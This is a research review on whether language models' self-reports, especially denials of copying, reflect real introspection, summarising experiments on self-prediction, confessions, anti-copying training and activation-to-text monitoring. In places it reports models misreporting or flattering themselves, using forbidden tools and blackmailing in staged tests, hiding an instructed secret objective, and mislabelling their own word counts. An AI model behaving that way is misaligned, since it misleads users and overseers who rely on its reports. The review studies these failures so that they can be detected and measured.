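Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year's worth of injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller finds that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it, though not decisively. The most promising candidates for introspection are commercial models that only their developers can test in this way. Since open models can produce similar results for less interesting reasons, Shiller thinks the companies must show that their models are different. Lindsey is also an author of both 2026 follow-up studies, on recognising text and on mechanisms, but Lederman and Mahowald and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide independent support for the detection results.

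On balance, the evidence supports the claim that some reports by some models depend on internal states that a reader could not have inferred from the text. The models detect these states unreliably, often misdescribe them, and may be responding to little more than a general sign that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald think this is enough for introspection, and point out that people may also notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent the details. Singh and colleagues require evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, which nobody has yet produced. For someone deciding whether to believe a model's report, how often such reports are wrong matters more than whether they are called introspection.

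### "I composed this rather than recalled it"

These experiments do not test whether a model can tell if it composed a passage or recalled it. The prefill experiment tests whether a word was the one the model was going to produce, not where the word came from. If a model has just recited a Keats ode and the user asks whether it meant to write those lines, it should say yes, because it was about to produce them and they match its earlier activations as well as any original sentence would.

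Self-recognition might even mislead a model, because G. and Lindsey note that models also have low entropy on memorised text. A model that treated its own confidence as a sign of authorship would therefore be especially likely to claim a passage it had memorised. The experiments by Singh and colleagues also cast doubt on claims of authorship, since these are claims about a text's source, and their models misidentified the source even when told the two possibilities. The addition case also shows that a model can learn a standard explanation without learning to check it.

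A direct test would have to change whether the model is recalling a passage while keeping the passage the same. Researchers could choose a text that the model has memorised and locate the components it needs to recite it. They would then run the model on the same conversation twice, once normally and once with those components suppressed, and ask each time whether the text came from memory. Because the words would be identical, they could not explain a difference in its answers. If the model answered "recalled" the first time and "composed" the second, its report would depend on the components it uses for recall.

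Even then, the suppression might have impaired the model more generally. Researchers usually guard against this by repeating the experiment with a random change of the same size. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that changes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, so the control should impair the model's other abilities as much as the suppression does, without affecting its memory of the passage.

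## Testing whether a self-report says anything about the particular model

Suppose 25 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a long copied passage, roughly the rate in the 2024 study of ordinary requests. If the model ends every answer with "Nothing here is copied", it is right 97.5 percent of the time. But a reader learns nothing from the statement, because the chance that an answer contains a long copied passage is 2.5 percent with or without the statement.

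Suppose another model also copies in 25 of its 1,000 answers. It flags 60 answers as copied, 15 of them correctly. It raises 45 false alarms and misses 10 copies, so its reports are correct for 945 answers, or 94.5 percent. That score is lower, but the flags are useful because copying occurs in 25 percent of the flagged answers and in about 1 percent of the others (10 of 940). An editor who checks only the flagged answers finds 15 of the 25 copies, whereas 60 answers picked at random would contain one or two on average.

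Even useful flags don't show that the model knows anything about itself. It may flag encyclopedia articles because it has learned that such articles often repeat existing text, and anyone who knows this could flag them too.

### Four controls

The simplest check is the generic-subject control, in which the tester asks the same question about AI assistants in general. For example, "How often do you copy when you write an encyclopedia article?" becomes "How often does a typical AI assistant copy when it writes an encyclopedia article?" If the general answers predict this model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself do, asking about the model itself has added nothing.

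However, a model asked about assistants in general might describe itself instead. So the tester can also ask other models about themselves and compare their answers with the first model's behaviour. If Gemini's account of its own copying predicts Claude's copying as well as Claude's account does, Claude's account isn't specific to Claude.

The tester can also give an outside model the same information the first model had, which in the example is the 1,000 answers. If the outside model also flags 60 and 15 of those flags are correct, the first model's flags are evidence that it can spot familiar text, not that it has privileged access.

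Finally, the tester should estimate how much of the behaviour is specific to this model. If all models copy most in encyclopedia articles and least in stories, a general answer about language models already predicts the pattern, and a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly improve on it. The self-report's failure to beat the other controls is then only weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, though it would be much stronger evidence if models differed widely.

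### Predicting nine kinds of behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied all four controls to nine measures of behaviour: demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, choosing a wrong answer that earns more points, using a forbidden tool under pressure, breaking an airline's rules as its customer service agent, transferring the airline's customers to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail in staged scenarios. Six of the study's twelve model entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

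The researchers measured each behaviour in several situations. For giving up correct answers, each exam subject was a situation. A model might give up 40 percent of its correct answers in law and 10 percent in chemistry. They asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0, even if that rate is close to its average, because its prediction, like a constant "Nothing here is copied", does not vary with its behaviour.

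The table gives the average correlation with the model's measured behaviour. The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the twelve entries.

| Information given | Model about itself | Model about AI in general | Outside analyst about the model | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 | – | .10 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | .19 | – | .28 | – |
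| The exact test items | .24 | .28 | – | .35 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself never did better than the alternatives. The difference between .24 and .28 is within the margin of error, so the general question did about as well as the question about the model itself.

The .35 for other models comes from averaging several models' answers, which evens out individual errors, so it doesn't mean that any one model's answers matched the target's behaviour better than the target's own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers about the exact items with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of the others. The correlations were .27 and .25, so the answers matched the model's own behaviour barely better than they matched the others'.

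Claude Sonnet 4 might likewise have scored higher because it is a better forecaster than some of the models it analysed. To rule this out, the researchers had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The models predicted the rest of their own record (.24) no better than the rest of another model's (.25).

The best predictor of the target model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of .53. Someone who wants to know where a new assistant is likely to misbehave would learn more from tests of existing assistants than from the new one's own account.

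### How much there was to know

To estimate the model-specific share of a behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar divided the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average by the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. They squared the result and subtracted it from 1. If the correlation is .6 and the highest possible is .9, the shared part is (.6/.9)², or .44, and the model-specific share is .56.

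For accuracy on exam questions, the share was about .04, because models do poorly on much the same subjects. For breaking the airline's rules, it was about .97, so a self-report could have captured a lot about the particular model. Yet even models shown the exact tasks reached only .11. This result is somewhat weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because the test had just seven situations and the models saw only the opening of what became a long exchange with a customer.

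Demographic bias is a fairer test because about three-quarters of the variation was specific to the model, and the test items contained everything the model would be given when it made the decision. Predictions about the model itself and about AI in general both reached .26.

After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated at .12 with its own behaviour, mainly because of the results for demographic bias and giving up correct answers. This remaining correlation could come from self-knowledge or from reading the items more carefully than other models do on average.

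Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four behaviours where the researchers could compare them with smaller ones, the larger models' correlation for direct self-reports was .02 higher, but the margin of error ran from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement is possible.

Copying was not among the nine behaviours, so applying these results to it requires a guess. Aerni and colleagues found that overlap with web text depended more on the task than on the model. If that is still true, the model-specific share for copying across tasks is probably small, and a model could predict fairly well where it copies just by knowing where assistants in general copy. Its answer would be useful to an editor even if it involved no self-knowledge.

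### Denials and flattering answers

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI in general changed the level of their answers. For the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. The gap was 9 points when they had the exact items. For accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance.

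The bias seems to come partly from how models understand the question. In a follow-up with the six smaller entries, 72 percent of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49 percent when the same question was about AI in general. Models tended to treat "would you" as a question about their policy and answered that they would not do it. They more often answered the general question with an estimate of how frequently such things happen. A user who asks "Do you copy?" may therefore get a statement of policy, even after asking for a number.

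Every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tools. The models that Blandfort and Pawar could score on this behaviour used them at an average measured rate of about 42 percent. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the ten test situations, so its prediction was correct. But because the other models made the same prediction, a reader could not have used it to identify GPT-5.5 as the safer choice.

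Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI in general because it removes much of the bias, but it doesn't make the individual estimates more accurate. When models were given only a description, their average error was 27 percentage points for AI in general and 25 for themselves. For the rate of choosing wrong answers that earn more points, their estimates for AI in general were 31 percentage points too high, while their predictions about themselves were 2 percentage points too low on average.

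### Training on the model's own record

A developer could try to supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own yes-or-no answers. They then tested how well each model could predict its own habit of agreeing. They measured this habit as how much more often the model affirmed a behaviour when doing so required a "yes" than when it required a "no".

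All four models predicted this habit better after training, but training also changed the habit. Before training, the correlation between Qwen2.5 72B's predictions and its behaviour was .76. After training, its predictions matched its old behaviour (.95) more closely than its new behaviour (.85).

A developer can measure the new behaviour and train again, but that may change the behaviour once more. The problem is smaller when training changes behaviour little, as with Gemma 4 31B, whose predictions fitted its old and new behaviour almost equally well. The training made the models better at describing themselves only on questions similar to those in the training examples.

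### Predicting a single answer

The best-known evidence for privileged access is older and concerns much smaller questions. In 2024, Binder and colleagues asked models about the answers they would give to particular prompts. For example, they might ask for the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether a number the model produced would be even, and whether the model would choose the option that made more money.

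The models could hardly do this at first. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, barely better than always giving the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. Both had the same evidence about the first model, so if the first model did better, that would suggest it had information about itself beyond those examples. They tested the models on kinds of prompts that were not in the training examples.

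| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage appeared in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. Extra examples didn't close the gap either; GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000.

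In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training data. They then asked it to predict its answers to other prompts. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent. If the model had only memorised facts about its former behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

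Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with early layers computing the answer it would give and later layers working out the second character of that answer. A model can't compute a whole story while processing one question about it, so this would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They couldn't predict the length of their response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be positive.

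The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

Similarity could also explain the positive results. Models may be better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most closely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a study that found no advantage beyond this similarity. It interprets a model's advantage in predicting itself as privileged access to the concepts the model has learned, but not as evidence that the model is aware of its own processing. A prediction is useful whichever explanation is right. But if similarity explains the advantage, a closely related model could do nearly as well, and the advantage should shrink as the outside model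 becomes more similar.

Later experiments with the same kind of comparison have been less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion weights to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did when trained on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain their own and each other's behaviour, and found that the explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

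### Explaining a decision already made

A model may have better access to a decision it has just made than to one it has yet to make. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations that 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave for their decisions. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's decision about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it.

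The researchers measured how much the explanation improved the guesses, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the guesses were right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 84 percent with it, accuracy rose by 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, a share of 20 percent. For the models' explanations, the share was between 11 and 37 percent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements also helped, but less than the originals. The share fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for the Gemma 3 models. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, including Gemma, whose models don't produce hidden reasoning that could have given them extra information.

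This is the strongest recent result in favour of self-knowledge, but it also shows that little of an explanation's value depends on self-knowledge. The outsider's explanations were 88 to 95 percent as useful as the model's own, depending on the model family. The similarity objection applies here too, because an outsider that gave the same answer may still have weighed the evidence differently.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all the guessing models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

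### One conversation or two

How well a model's reports match its behaviour can also depend on whether both happen in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific tasks, then gave them the tasks. They repeated this about 54 times per model with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts, and checked whether a model's behaviour varied along with its reports.

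In a single conversation, the correlation for three of the tasks averaged .40, which is within the usual range for the correlation between people's intentions and actions. The results differed when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence honestly | .67 | .53 |
| Agreeing with a wrong majority | .47 | −.07 |
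| Taking risks in a card game | .22 | .12 |

The models' reports about agreeing with others were fairly stable between the two set-ups, but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour, since a model tends to adopt a policy it has just evaluated. The report then matches the behaviour because the model acts on its earlier answer, and that answer wouldn't have predicted what the model does for a user who never asked. When the researchers combined the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between reports and behaviour across conversations.

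In a fourth task, which measured stereotyped associations, the relationship was reversed. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −.59 within one conversation and −.66 across two. A reader could use these reports to predict the behaviour, but only by knowing that the relationship was reversed.

A model's promise to write original text may itself reduce how much the model copies later in the same conversation. A tester who wants to know how the model writes for other users therefore has to ask about copying in one conversation and collect the text in another.

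Kocielnik and colleagues also tried a standard personality questionnaire, which predicted almost nothing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for language models, with 300 items on habits such as hedging and needless refusals. Most of its scores didn't match the models' behaviour either, so the human vocabulary of the standard questionnaire is probably not the only problem. The scores for wordiness did match, which slightly supports self-reports about writing, although wordiness is easy to see in a text, and developers and users often complain about it.

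### Models that don't know their own version

A model can't have much specific knowledge of itself if it doesn't know which model it is. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt. They knew which family they belonged to but not their tier (such as Haiku or Opus) or version. The system prompt in a chat app normally supplies this information. Some models also get the company wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name* quotes reasoning in which Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prepares to introduce itself as Claude.

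Variengien also asked the models to estimate their score on an index of general ability. Recent models underestimated their scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as the much less capable Haiku 5.5. The models hardly changed their estimates even when they could search the web and run code to test themselves. Most of the changes they made came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released after that date.

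Variengien acknowledges that these were quick experiments, but they fit the idea that a model's picture of itself comes from text about earlier models. Such a picture would always be out of date, and more so when models improve quickly.

Models can underestimate their own ability and still show the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar found, because that bias is relative to other AI systems. Given only a description, the models they tested underestimated their own accuracy by 8 percentage points and that of AI in general by 15.

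### Why the results differ

Most studies that found an advantage for self-reports asked the model about a single answer, while most that found none asked about a tendency. A model can work out what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" while it processes the question. But to learn how often it gives in when users dispute its answers to legal questions, it would have to hold many such conversations and count the times it gave in.

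Blandfort and Pawar tested this difference by repeating the training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for its reports about its tendencies rose only from .18 to .19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the features of a single answer are present in the activations that produce it, whereas a tendency isn't represented in any one computation. They didn't examine the activations to test this.

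A study of confidence provides similar evidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On questions similar to those in training, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how consistently a model answered. A model can derive its consistency from the probabilities it computes for that question, but whether the answer is true depends on facts outside the model.

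The choice of behaviour to test also matters. General knowledge of AI assistants doesn't help predict the second character of Llama's next answer, so predicting it depends almost entirely on knowledge specific to Llama. Assistants in general are well known to give in to users, so a model's report that it does so adds less information. Two studies, one by Binder and colleagues and one by Blandfort and Pawar, found that outsiders predicted this behaviour at least as well as the model did.

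The results from Kocielnik and colleagues conflict less with the others than they first appear to. Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model with itself under different settings, including different system prompts, and had no control questions about AI in general. The model's reports and behaviour could both vary with its instructions, and an outside model given the same instructions might have predicted both.

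Asking a model whether its finished text contains copied material favours the model in one respect, because the question is about a single output. But the output is long, and because it is already written, the model can read it instead of simulating it. Any other model can read it too, so comparing the model's reports with an outside reader's is the most important control for reports about copying.

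Even an advantage over that reader would be ambiguous, because a model may recognise a passage it has memorised when a model with different training data doesn't, regardless of who wrote the text. A tester could check for this by also showing the model texts by other authors that contain passages it has memorised. If it flags those just as often, it is recognising the passages rather than reporting how it wrote its own text. The distinction might not matter to an editor, since either ability would help to find copied passages.

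## Making self-reports more accurate, or replacing them

When a model copies text and denies it, its developer can train it to copy less or to report its copying more accurately. Users can't train the model, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on what it reports.

### Training a model to copy less

The method in *ParaPO* trains a model to prefer a paraphrase to a passage it has memorised. The researchers gave a model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. A larger model then reworded each passage. For an original passage x and its paraphrase y, training reduces the following number, called the loss:

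−log σ(β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

Here π is the probability the model now gives a passage, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the paraphrase's probability while halving the original's, the loss falls to 0.22.

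After this training, Llama 3.1 8B copied less in every test. When given the start of a book passage, it reproduced more than half of the continuation in 1.6 percent of cases, down from 15.6 percent. For web passages, the rate fell from 33.4 to 21.6 percent. In its stories, poems and speeches, the share of 11-grams that also occur in the Pile fell from 17.3 to 12.9 percent.

The model also lost most of its ability to quote on request. It had correctly recited the openings of 26.5 percent of the public-domain books and poems in a test, but only 1.5 percent afterwards. Its scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by about 3 to 5 points. Qwen2.5 7B kept more of its ability to quote, dropping from 31.0 to 12.5 percent, and its mathematics score rose.

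To keep the model able to quote, the researchers also trained a version in which the system prompt turns copying on or off. Training favoured the paraphrase when the prompt contained "Copying: No" and the original when it contained "Copying: Yes". They mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities. The table gives results for Tulu 3 8B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B.

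| Version | Web passages reproduced | 11-grams in creative writing found in the Pile | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| With a prompt against copying | 16.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| After *ParaPO* training | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| With the switch, "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| With the switch, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The switch works fairly well, although the model follows instructions less reliably when the switch is set to "No". Setting it to "Yes" brings back almost all the quotations, so the passages must still be in the weights. After this kind of training, a model that says it doesn't reproduce its training data can therefore be closer to the truth, but it would still be wrong to say it hasn't memorised that data.

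Ordinary post-training can also lower the score. Before it, the model in the first row had a score of 17.3 percent for creative writing, about twice its score afterward. The prompt against copying barely lowered the creative writing score, whereas the ban that Aerni and colleagues tried more than halved the overlap of the Llama 3.1 models. The two experiments used different prompts, tasks and measures, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

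*ParaPO* reduced long matches but left the share of five-grams found in the Pile almost unchanged. The researchers suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorised text only after reproducing a long stretch of it. They tested models with no more than eight billion weights, and the method doesn't target paraphrasing. After this training, the model's denials of copying are more often true, but the training gives it no new information about its own writing.

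### Learning to choose and learning to report

A model can sometimes learn to describe its own behaviour without being trained on descriptions of it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had five hidden weights between −100 and 100 for features of the product. Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing a washing machine and has a weight of −100 for noise and −40 for price, with both features scaled from 0 to 1. A machine with a noise level of .2 and a price of .9 scores −20 − 36, or −56. One with a noise level of .7 and a price of .1 scores −70 − 4, or −74, so the first machine is the right choice. The training examples included the products and the right choice but never the weights.

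In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, and compared its answers with the weights they had inferred from its choices. Partway through training, the weights behind Qwen3 32B's choices had a correlation of .82 with the hidden weights, but its reports had a correlation of only .25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, these correlations were .92 and .83, although no training example had asked for a report. The model couldn't have used common sense to work out the answers, because the hidden weights were random.

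Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but they didn't learn to report accurately. In two of them, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, which the researchers can't explain.

Accurate reporting seems to depend on which layers store what a model has learned. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3 14B's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for later layers to put it into words, which fits the one-way flow of information through the layers.

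The researchers then looked for a way to detect accurate reporting without reading the reports. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then compared the two sets of scores. The resulting measure, attribution similarity, is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Across 32 matched pairs of models, it averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones.

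The scores of the two groups overlap, so the measure can't show whether a particular model is accurate. All the models that reported accurately started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the extra training might explain part of the difference. Five weights for a washing machine are also much simpler than the reasons for a sentence in an essay.

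### Training on explanations that experiments can check

Developers can directly train a model to report accurately if they have correct explanations to train it on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) obtained such explanations from experiments on the models. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded how Qwen3 8B's answer changed when they removed it. They then asked the model to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, to what.

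Before training, Qwen3 got both parts right in 8.9 percent of cases. It predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. After training, it was right in 83.4 percent of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3, reached 58.1 percent.

The gap was smaller when the task was to predict the effect of replacing some of Qwen3's activations. For example, the researchers had Qwen3 complete "Paris is the capital of" after replacing some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". Training raised Qwen3's accuracy from 5.0 to 64.0 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama.

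In another task, Llama 3.1 8B learned to describe which inputs make a given feature active, and was then tested on features it had not seen in training. Its descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions, compared with 58.5 for reusing the description of the most similar training feature. The model had therefore learned to do more than look up the closest match. It also outscored this lookup method on complete activations, a kind of input not used in its training.

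In the feature task, however, closely related models did equally well. Llama 3 8B and the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 or 74.1, depending on how the researchers converted the activations for it. These results support the view that similarity between models explains much of what looks like self-knowledge.

Fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record can change the behaviour it is supposed to describe. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training one copy of the model to explain another copy that they leave unchanged. A developer using this method would have to keep the unchanged copy in service and run the explainer alongside it. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes cases, people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

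### Rewarding a model for admitting failures

A model may have the relevant information and still not report it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. The researchers then tested it on long tasks where the system prompt gave it a second objective and instructed it to keep that objective secret.

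Before the training, the model never admitted to the hidden objective when asked directly. Afterwards, it nearly always did, and it admitted to an objective it did not have in at most 1 percent of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted to with the share of its admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

This transfer is striking because the training dialogues contained no secrets. But the model admitted to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it, and it had achieved the hidden objective in 45 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task. It could also read the objective in its system prompt, whereas nothing in the text of a memorised sentence marks it as memorised.

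OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and assesses whether the answer followed each one. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the count was wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

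OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that were unlike its training and designed to provoke failures. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. The share of failures it confessed to depends on how often it broke instructions. If it broke them in 60 percent of cases, it confessed to about 93 percent of its failures, but if it broke them in 10 percent, it confessed to only 56 percent.

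Almost all the missed confessions involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected. Copying is likely to produce many more undetected mistakes, because when a model reuses a sentence unprompted, the transcript may contain no sign of it. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation for it.

### More accurate or only more convincing

Rewarding a model for its self-reports may teach it to write reports that the judge believes, whether or not they are accurate. A judge that cannot search for copied text can assess only whether a report about copying is plausible. With such a judge, a model might learn to admit to copying "a few common phrases" in encyclopedia articles and to say that its stories are original. These reports would sound candid and often be right, but they would be based only on the type of text.

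OpenAI's experiment with a deliberately weak judge is somewhat reassuring. The model learned to write main answers that exploited the judge's errors, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one coherent enough to convince the judge. That makes sense for word counts, which anyone can check in the text, but not for copying, because the evidence is outside the text and an invented account is no harder to produce than a true one.

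A held-out test, which uses cases unlike those used to train the model's self-reports, can show whether the reports have become more accurate or just more convincing. The tester would collect pairs of the model's answers that match in subject, style and length, where a search has found a long copied passage in only one. None of the sources or types of text should have appeared in the self-report training examples. The model would then identify the answer with the copied passage and explain its choice, and readers who can't look anything up would rate how convincing the explanation is.

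Suppose training raises the share of explanations that readers find convincing from 60 to 90 percent, but the model still picks the right answer only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Training has then made its reports more persuasive but not more accurate. If the model's accuracy does rise, the tester should train an outside model on the same examples as a control.

### Blocking long matches

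An output filter makes the model's own account of whether it is copying less important. While the model writes, software can look up the latest text in an index of existing works. When a match reaches a set length, the software stops the answer or makes the model continue with a different token. The operator can then promise that no answer repeats more than, say, 100 consecutive characters from a named collection. Outsiders can test this promise because it is about the system's output rather than the model's intentions.

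The length is difficult to choose. At the match rates that Aerni and colleagues found, a limit of 30 characters would interrupt nearly every answer, while a limit of 1,000 would let whole paragraphs through. Such a filter also blocks legitimate quotations unless someone programs exceptions.

Missing slightly altered copies is a bigger weakness of a filter that looks for exact matches. Forcing the model to pick a different token could make the problem worse, because the model may change one word and then go back to copying the original.

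### Translating activations into text

Developers can also examine a model's activations instead of asking it for an explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations for a single token at one layer and describes them in a few paragraphs. The other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone.

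Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activations more accurately. If always guessing the average activations gives a squared error of 10, and rebuilding them from the descriptions gives 3, the descriptions account for 70 percent of the variance. The finished tools' descriptions accounted for 60 to 80 percent.

One test case shows how the method can help check a claim about sources. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, so a user would have assumed the number came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool returned its answer and then relied on its own result. A separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

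The descriptions can also identify something that affects the output. When the researchers repeated the experiment on planned rhymes with Opus 4.6, the description of the activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. This changed the rhyme in roughly half of the attempts, most often to "mouse" or "house".

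However, the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The share of false statements about the input stayed roughly constant during training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. So training can improve a measurable score without making the text more truthful.

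Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more cautiously recommend reading the descriptions for their themes rather than their details. They put more trust in a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. These rules of thumb come from statements about the input, which people can compare with the text. Statements about what the model was thinking are much harder to check. A theme such as "formal historical chronicle" also would not tell an editor whether the model had memorised the sentence.

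The method also requires a lot of computation, because it produces about 500 tokens of description for each token it examines. This makes it impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens unless researchers select parts of them.

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring models in production. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning may reveal less about newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Users of commercial models can't run these tools because they have no access to the activations, though Anthropic has released versions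 for some open models.

### Deciding whether to rely on a claim today

Whether to rely on a model's claim about how it wrote something depends first on what would happen if the claim were false. A borrowed sentence may not matter in private notes, but it could in a book or a student's thesis. If a mistake would have serious consequences and you can't check the claim, it's best to make the decision you would have made if the model had said nothing.

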